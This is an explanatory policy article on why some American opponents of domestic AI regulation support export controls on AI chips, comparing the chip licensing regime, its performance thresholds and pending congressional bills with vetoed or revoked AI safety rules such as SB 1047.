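# Why Some Opponents of AI Regulation Support Export Controls on AI Chips

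## The two policies and how they came together

The United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China in some form since October 2022, under presidents of both parties. Domestically, the federal government has placed few binding rules on the companies that build AI systems, and since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to stop the states from writing their own. Many American politicians, officials and analysts support both policies. They want developers to be free to build and release AI systems, and the government to keep the best AI chips out of China.

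### The light-touch position

Opponents of domestic AI rules often appeal to permissionless innovation, a doctrine that the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised in a 2014 book of that name. Under this doctrine, people may build and sell a new technology by default, and governments correct problems once they know what they are. Much of this correction happens through existing laws. A court can award damages for a defective product, and a consumer agency can pursue a fraud, whether or not AI was involved.

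An ex ante rule, by contrast, is a requirement that someone must meet before starting an activity. A drug company has to show regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A newspaper needs no approval to print, though a person it libels can sue afterwards. Thierer and others in this tradition still accept prior restraint where the harm would be severe and irreversible, which is known as the catastrophic-risk exception.

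Deregulatory advocates, who usually call their position light-touch, apply this doctrine to AI. They oppose new AI-specific duties on developers at home and prefer existing law, applied after harm occurs. One of their demands is that no agency should license AI models, so that a company needs no permit to train or release one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed such a requirement in May 2023, when he told a Senate panel that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable systems.

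Light-touch advocates also want federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on discrimination by automated decision systems, and in 2025 California passed one on safety disclosures by the largest developers. The advocates fear that developers will have to comply with the laws of fifty states, and that the strictest state will in effect set the rules for the whole country.

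They also want developers to stay free to publish open models. The developer of an open model posts its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can take back the copies afterwards, which is why some critics want checks before release and why defenders of open models regard such checks as a ban in practice.

### Chips and the machines that make them

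An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Training a large model consists mostly of this arithmetic, which thousands of linked chips perform for weeks or months. The industry calls this processing capacity compute. A developer with less compute has to train smaller models, take longer to train them, or serve fewer users.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the leading AI chips, including the H100, the H200 and the weaker H20, but other companies manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors. The fast memory that sits beside them comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

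The factories depend in turn on chipmaking tools. The most important is the lithography machine, which uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths can draw finer features, which let a manufacturer fit more circuitry on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, the shortest wavelength in commercial use. An older type of machine uses deep ultraviolet light. The best of these, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory can make much finer features with immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States dominate the supply of tools for many of the other steps.

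Only a few firms hold these positions because each spent decades and many billions of dollars reaching them, working closely with a handful of customers and specialist suppliers. A newcomer has neither the know-how nor the customers to learn from. Even ASML relies on an American subsidiary in San Diego for the light source in its extreme-ultraviolet machines. As a result, a few governments acting together can deny a country the best chips and the means of making them. The United States can also restrict some foreign products on its own through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology.

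### Chip controls, 2019 to 2026

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending specified goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces American export controls. But an early success against China's chip industry came through diplomacy, after a Chinese customer ordered an extreme-ultraviolet machine from ASML. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* (2026), published by the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed in 2019, and the machine never shipped.

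The present system dates from 7 October 2022, when BIS began to require a licence for exports to China of chips above certain thresholds of processing power and chip-to-chip speed. The rule also covered chipmaking tools and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with models for the Chinese market whose chip-to-chip speed fell just below the threshold. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the thresholds to cover those models. It also extended licensing to countries in Central Asia and the Middle East. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) attributes this extension partly to officials' worry that chips sold there would end up in China. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

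The Biden administration's last and most ambitious measure was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. Earlier controls had concentrated on China and on places from which chips might reach it. The diffusion rule covered sales of the most powerful chips to every country, as well as the weights of some advanced models. Its designers wanted to keep the largest computing clusters and the strongest AI systems in the United States and a small group of allies, without disrupting most ordinary trade. They also wanted bargaining power, so the rule allowed governments that accepted American security standards to obtain more chips.

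As the Carnegie Endowment describes it, the rule divided the world into three groups:

- Close US allies faced almost no restrictions.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained cut off from advanced chips.
- Everyone else fell into a middle group, with caps. A company there could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and a country could receive 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington.

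Large American cloud companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security and reporting conditions and kept most of their advanced chips in the United States. They could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. For models trained on the largest clusters, companies could not store the weights in arms-embargoed countries and could export them only to organisations with headquarters in the favoured group.

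India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland were all in the middle group, and India and Israel were among those that complained. The rule never took practical effect, because BIS announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulations and insulted friendly countries by treating them as second-tier. The first two reasons are the standard light-touch objections to domestic AI rules, which the Trump administration here applied to a chip control. The formal repeal came in a regulation of November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

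Dropping the diffusion rule left the older controls on China in place, and the administration has gone back and forth on how strictly to apply them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence for China. In July it reversed itself and promised to grant the licences, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of those chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore show how far the administration was willing to loosen the controls, but not how much computing power China gained.

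In November 2026, the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had found that they could rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre instead of importing them. BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though many US-owned buyers are exempt. The list of five countries bears out what Carnegie Endowment analysts predicted in 2025, that smuggling would move each time Washington closed a route and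 that officials who abandoned the diffusion rule would end up adding countries one batch at a time.

### Deregulation at home

On the domestic side, President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that, among many other things, required developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Developers did not need permission to proceed, but light-touch advocates saw the requirement as a first step towards licensing. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which directed agencies to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

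With federal duties gone, attention turned to the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. The count somewhat overstates the opposition, because supporters abandoned the measure once they knew it would lose. Still, a Republican Senate had rejected the light-touch camp's main legislative demand.

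Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, the clearest official statement of the two policies together. It called on agencies to remove regulations that hinder AI, encouraged open models, and proposed to steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. It also called for stronger enforcement of chip export controls, including location checks on advanced chips, and for new controls on components of chipmaking tools that earlier rules had missed. The plan presented both sets of proposals as ways to win a race for AI dominance. Because it also proposed selling American AI systems, including chips, to as many friendly countries as possible, the export controls it supported were aimed at rivals.

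Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to override state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill to which members of Congress often attach measures that might fail alone. The final text included neither the preemption language nor the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones. The White House had wanted only the preemption language to pass. An opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, links the chip measure's omission to a meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the push for a federal statute continued.

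By late 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI that she had written with the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one and would add disclosure and audit requirements. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Such a bill would set a national minimum, which is nearly the opposite of what the light-touch camp means by preemption.

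### The 2027 defence bill

The main contest over chip exports has moved to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Commerce Department can currently allow or block exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, and the sponsors of several bills want to change that. The Senate's version of the defence bill includes three of them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in sales of advanced chips to China, and Lau and colleagues report that a revised text would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors and report suspected diversion to the government.

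The third, the Match Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China and servicing it there. Under the Senate text, as the newsletter Amuse on X describes it, Washington would have 150 days to act, with a single waiver of up to 90 more. If an ally had not adopted equivalent rules by then, the Commerce Department would have to regulate. The newsletter opposes the bill, arguing that it would limit the president's flexibility in negotiations. A further proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over the renting of computing power abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

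As of 3 December 2026, the defence bill had not become law. The House passed its version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In the Senate, the Armed Services Committee approved a text by 18 votes to 9 in June, but a motion to advance the bill on 14 July won 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60, as Guldogan (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks $1.15 trillion defense authorization bill*. The dispute was over spending levels and the conflict with Iran, and chips played no part in it. In mid-November, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed a compromise text among the things Congress had to negotiate and pass.

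Support for the chip measures has since grown, partly because of a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American authorities had investigated for smuggling. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both want chip restrictions in the final bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The White House's position is less clear. By 11 November it had contributed language on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act and technical comments on the Match Act, but The Korea Times found that it had endorsed neither.

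Light-touch advocates object to rules that would make American companies get the government's permission before training or releasing an AI model, but many of them support export controls, which require permission to sell the chips such models run on.

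## What a chip export control requires, compared with the AI rules its supporters oppose

### Classifying the chip

Suppose Nvidia agrees to sell 1,000 H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. Before shipping them, Nvidia has to classify the chip against the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of goods with both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. Whether a chip belongs there depends mostly on a score called total processing performance, or TPP.

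The score took its present form in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original rules of a year earlier. The formula is short:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Most AI chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score at either precision. A manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision, and BIS takes the highest result anyway.

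A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS counts the speed without sparsity, which is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8, the number of bits, gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, which is below the threshold.

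The H20 therefore scores about half the limit, but BIS also set lower thresholds for data-centre chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise link many small chips together. These thresholds use performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The entry covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and so a density of 2.9. It falls outside the first category because its TPP is 32 points too low, and outside the second because its density is less than 10 percent too low.

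TPP measures arithmetic but not memory. A chip answering users' questions often has to wait for data, so the H20 was better at this work than its TPP suggested. Its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, against 3,350 for the H100. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) demanded a licence for the H20 in April 2025, its letter to Nvidia cited memory and chip-to-chip speed. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for the H200, added memory bandwidth to the test. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider sales to customers in China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

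| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to a customer in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Under 4,800, but BIS required a licence by letter |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Licence; BIS may consider it |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Licence; BIS may consider it |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Licence; BIS may consider it |
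| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Licence; BIS presumes refusal |

These scores come from the manufacturers' published speeds, and they are consistent with what others have reported. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets a limit of 12,000,000 TPP for a whole data centre. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that to about 750 H100s or H200s. At 15,832 TPP each, the limit works out to 758 chips. The January limits are just above the MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200 as an example. BIS seems to have set those limits to fit chips that the president had already decided to allow.

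### The buyer, the application and the conditions

Nvidia next has to look at where the chips are going and who will own them. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, so Nvidia needs a licence to export chips in entry 3A090 to any customer there. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that the requirement also covers overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia therefore needs a licence to supply the Shanghai firm's Singapore subsidiary too. BIS now reviews H200 exports to Shanghai on their merits, but it still presumes that it will refuse exports of the same chips to the Singapore subsidiary.

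The buyer might also appear on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company many goods that unlisted companies in the same country can buy without one, and BIS usually refuses. Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, are both on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended that change until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Amuse on X cites this concession as proof of how useful a negotiable export rule can be.

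The applicant files online. Officials at the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review the application alongside Commerce and have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case moves up through committees that Commerce chairs, and it can reach the president. The outcome depends heavily on whether reviewers start from a presumption of denial, under which the applicant will almost certainly lose, or review case by case, weighing the particular sale. The Shanghai sale would have faced a presumption of denial until January 2026. The January rule put into effect Trump's December decision to allow H200 sales, with the government's share set at 25 percent (JD Supra, 2026).

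To get case-by-case review, Nvidia must certify a long list of things. The main ones are:

- The sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The total computing power of H200s that it has exported to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what it has shipped to US customers.
- The buyer is not a military or intelligence user, and no such user will get remote access to the chips.
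- The buyer screens its own customers, and Nvidia has given BIS the names of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone whom it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chip's performance.

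The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that sending the chips through the United States also lets the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff. BIS estimated that the standard application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, but that excludes nearly all the work of gathering this information.

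Much of what Nvidia must promise concerns the conduct of others in China, where American inspectors have little access. Tang and Tran, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, doubt that anyone can audit that conduct. Chips can move after they arrive, shell companies can hide the real user, and Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work. The conditions are strict as written, and the practical burden falls mostly on the exporter, over which the US government has authority.

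Wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the controls, carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil violations, which need no proof of intent, carry fines of up to about $375,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. If the 1,000 H200s cost $30,000 each, an unlicensed sale could bring a civil fine of $60 million. BIS can also ban a company from exporting at all.

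### Reaching factories abroad

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so without the testing requirement the chips could go to Shanghai without entering the United States. BIS would still have authority over them under the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies US controls to a product made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the direct product of such technology or software. TSMC's factories use American machines and its customers design chips with American software, so very few advanced chips fall outside a rule like this.

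The first Trump administration applied the rule to Huawei in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for the company. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the rule to chipmaking tools but exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. The US government had generally tightened its own rules first and given those two governments time to catch up. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, many in Congress have decided that this grace period is over.

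Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes two separate restrictions in the Match Act. One would ban sales of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines to any customer in China. An earlier text also banned tools for cryogenic etching, which carve deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, but an amendment removed that ban. The other restriction would cover everything that goes to particular companies. A Republican sponsor's office names them as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, and says that their plants would lose foreign equipment, servicing and technical support (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so losing servicing would also affect machines that China already owns.

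The House and Senate texts set different deadlines. A late March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) gave American agencies 150 days to tighten the rules on American-made tools, and it addressed allies under a heading about the exhaustion of diplomacy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 36 votes to 8 in April, and that text, according to Amuse on X, gives allies 240 days. The Senate's deadline is shorter, but its one waiver can extend it to 240 days. If an ally missed the deadline, Washington would apply the foreign direct product rule to its companies. ChinaTalk explains that if ASML kept servicing Chinese machines, the United States could cut it off from American technology, fine it and seize assets.

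Existing law is less strict than the bill, directing the president to seek matching controls from allies "to the extent possible", and Amuse on X argues that this flexibility has worked. In September 2024 ASML told investors that licensing for two of its immersion machines would move from the US government to the Dutch government, because the Dutch had aligned their rules with American ones. The Dutch government and the European Union object to the bill, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that China supplied 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and warns that a ban would tighten supplies of the ordinary chips used in cars and household electronics.

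Supporters of light-touch AI regulation fear that the strictest state will in effect set the rules for the whole country. The foreign direct product rule is designed to do something similar between countries. A Dutch company selling a Dutch machine to a Chinese customer has to obey the strictest government whose technology is in the machine.

### Rules without comment or review

When an ordinary federal agency wants to impose a new duty, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and usually wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. Advocates of deregulation have long valued these procedures because they slow regulators down.

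The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from almost all of this. The January rule took effect the day it was published, with no prior proposal. The November rule on remote access also took effect on publication, followed by 60 days for comments. The act also rules out ordinary judicial review, so Nvidia could not challenge the number 21,000 in court as arbitrary. It could still claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, and a company facing a civil fine is entitled to a hearing. But courts usually defer to the executive branch on national security, and an exporter that sues BIS will still need its approval for future licenses.

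BIS can impose a control without writing a general rule by sending a company a letter, as it did with the H20. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this order the first use of export controls on an AI model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew the models from everyone until the government reversed the decision.

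Officials can also decline to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Nvidia scandal, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Trump said that one side wanted to be friendly with China, that the other wanted a "blowup", and that both views were acceptable, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. This gives exporters little guidance for planning a year ahead.

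The Bureau of Industry and Security declared the January rule exempt from Executive Order 14192, Trump's deregulation order of January 2025, which tells agencies to find ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. The order makes an exception for rules whose main benefit is to national security, and the Bureau said the chip rule met that condition.

### SB 1047 and the 2023 order

The two AI measures that light-touch advocates fought hardest in 2023 and 2024 were milder than chip export controls. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or help cause "critical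 harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable, but the developer made that judgment and didn't need an agency's approval.

Biden's order of October 2023 required only reports. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilisation. Companies training models above the same 10^26 threshold had to report their training runs, their test results and how they protected their models' weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, warned against state AI laws in *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024), which found almost no regulation in the order apart from "a modest reporting requirement".

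| | Chip export control | SB 1047 (vetoed) | 2023 order (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | BIS must license the sale | None; the developer must prepare a safety plan and judge the risk itself | None; the developer must report |
| Compute threshold | 4,800 TPP per chip, with lower limits for dense chips | Training run above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training run above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data |
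| Customer identification | Exporter checks ownership, use and remote users | Operators of the largest clusters identify customers able to train a covered model | Commerce told to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers |
| Agency discretion | BIS can refuse, add conditions or change the rules without notice | Attorney general can sue; a state board could revise the threshold from 2027 | Commerce can revise the thresholds and reporting details |
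| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; civil fines up to twice the sale's value | Where harm or imminent danger results, up to 10 percent of the training run's computing cost, then 30 percent | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful refusal |

The export control is the strictest of the three in every row. It is more like the licensing agency that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 than like SB 1047, because a company has to wait for an official's approval. SB 1047 also included an outside check, and would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The January rule requires a certificate from the independent laboratory before each shipment leaves the country.

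The thresholds are hard to compare directly, because TPP measures a chip's speed, while SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations measures the total work in a training run. About 30,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, would need a little over three months to perform that many operations. The November rule requires a licence once a foreign data centre provides Chinese-headquartered companies with the equivalent of about 750 H100s, which at the same efficiency would need more than ten years. BIS's rule therefore applies to Chinese customers at a small fraction of the scale at which SB 1047 would have applied to an American developer.

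Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, although a small model in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous than a large one in a harmless setting. Many critics who favour light regulation agreed that computing power is a poor proxy for risk. The technical thresholds in the chip controls have had similar problems. Nvidia designed one product to fall within the 2022 limits and another to fall within the 2023 limits, and BIS had to restrict the H20 by letter because its formula did not account for memory. A sceptic can reasonably take this as evidence that regulators are bad at setting technical thresholds, but that evidence would also count against the export controls.

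Chip export controls and rules such as SB 1047 differ in who has to comply and for what purpose. A developer in Ohio can buy 100,000 H100s and train any model it likes without asking BIS. Americans need a licence to supply certain foreign customers, but have few other duties under the chip rules as long as the chips and their users stay in the United States. SB 1047 would have applied to the development of the model itself, even if the model never left the country. This large difference explains why an advocate of light regulation who cares mainly about the freedom to build and experiment can accept a licence requirement for chip sales to Shanghai but be alarmed by a required safety plan for a developer in San Francisco. In practice, the controls also affect business within the United States, because they bring customer checks and chip tracking to American companies.

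SB 1047 let developers go ahead if they took reasonable care, and it held every developer above its threshold to the same standard. The export control has no safety standard that a Chinese buyer could meet to get a B200. It is meant to leave a rival with less computing power, so the fact that a Chinese lab is well run is, if anything, a stronger reason to refuse. BIS can enforce the control without knowing how dangerous a model might be. It needs to know the chip's speed, which can be measured, and the buyer's identity, which is harder to establish. A safety regulator would have to predict what a model will do before anybody has used it, and light-touch advocates doubt that anyone can do that well enough to justify delaying a release.

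The administration has followed this division in its own measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a 30-day government review of new models' cyber capabilities before release, but Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the review is voluntary and that the order disclaims any licensing of AI.

### Whether this counts as regulating AI

In an October 2025 Guardian article, Alanoca and Lévesque, doctoral researchers at Stanford and Harvard, argue that American deregulation of AI is largely a myth. They say the US government intervenes heavily in AI hardware through export controls and trade policy, which people who think of regulation as rules for chatbots do not notice. *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI* (2025), the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the article, stresses that the argument applies to both Biden and Trump. Alanoca and Lévesque call US policy "a strategic choice about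 where to intervene" and find it hard to justify a hands-off approach to social harms when the government acts so readily on chips. They want officials to be more open about how and why they regulate.

This description is hard to fault. Exporters need a licence that BIS can refuse, and those who ignore this requirement can go to prison. That is regulation in any ordinary sense of the word, and it covers a product that AI developers cannot do without.

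A light-touch advocate's best reply is to accept the description and defend the choice. Almost everything a government does about energy, immigration or trade affects AI developers in some way, and few people in the camp object to all of it. They argue more narrowly that Americans should be free to build or release a model without first satisfying a new AI-specific rule, and an export control leaves that freedom mostly intact. Someone can also accept the state's role in keeping military technology from a rival without accepting its role in policing biased hiring software, because victims of discrimination can already sue under existing law, while no court can order China to return an advantage. On this view, Alanoca and Lévesque have mistaken two policies with different purposes for a double standard.

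The reply answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it weakens some of the light-touch camp's favourite practical arguments against AI rules. That camp often argues that officials cannot keep up with the technology, that compute thresholds go out of date, and that paperwork favours big companies that can afford lawyers. BIS rewrites its thresholds every year or so, and its H200 application requires supply data, customer lists and laboratory certificates. Anyone who accepts those burdens to keep chips from China has conceded that they can be justified. To oppose SB 1047, they then have to argue that the danger it addressed was smaller or more speculative than the danger from China, or that ordinary law could deal with it afterwards.

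## Who supports both positions, and how common the combination is

Most people in this debate can be grouped by whether they support new AI-specific rules for American developers and whether they want the United States to make it harder for China to get advanced chips. Some oppose new rules and support tighter chip controls, but other combinations are also common. Anthropic wants wider chip controls and also supported California's 2025 law on safety disclosures. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, opposed state AI laws and wanted fewer limits on chip sales.

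Some people want tighter controls on chipmaking tools than on chips, so saying that someone "supports export controls" can obscure their view on chips. Many others discuss either AI regulation or export controls, but never both. Their enthusiasm for beating China doesn't show whether they support the controls, because opponents of the controls also say they want America to win. Positions also change over time. The Trump administration alone has changed course on chips for China four times since April 2025.

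### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and using AI to create jobs. He warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and cited the European Union's rules for online platforms as an example to avoid.

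Vance made the pledge about chips under the first priority, American dominance. He wanted the most powerful AI systems built in the United States with chips designed and made by Americans. According to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that authoritarian regimes had used stolen AI for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes. He then promised to "safeguard American AI and chip technologies from theft and misuse", to work with allies to extend those protections, and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people".

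Vance held both views in some form, but he was vague about chips. He promised to stop theft, which would still allow large chip sales to China. His promise to close "pathways" goes further because legal sales are pathways too, but he didn't say which sales he would stop. Ten months later, the administration agreed to H200 sales to China. EU officials in his audience wanted Trump to lift Biden's limits on chip exports to some member states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*.

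The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a statement of permissionless innovation. Its article *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* discusses regulation, European policy and competition with China at some length but doesn't mention the chip pledge, so it doesn't show whether R Street supports or opposes chip controls.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House was more specific in July 2025, when it published the AI Action Plan. The text, which AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, reproduces in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three parts, or pillars. Deregulation is in the first and export controls are in the third. In the first pillar the White House declared AI too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether the bureaucracy was state or federal, and gave agencies several jobs:

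- The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal rules were holding AI back.
- The budget office would work with every agency to revise or repeal such rules, under the same deregulation order from which BIS later exempted its H200 rule.
- Agencies that fund AI projects would consider a state's AI laws before awarding money, and the Federal Communications Commission would examine whether those laws interfered with its own work.
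- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would review investigations begun under Biden and try to change or cancel past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The instruction to the Federal Trade Commission goes beyond the usual light-touch position because the White House also wanted to relax some enforcement of existing law.

It also allowed for some rules. States could still pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. Government scientists would work with developers to test the most powerful models for cyber and weapons risks. Research institutions that take federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and the White House wanted to enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises.

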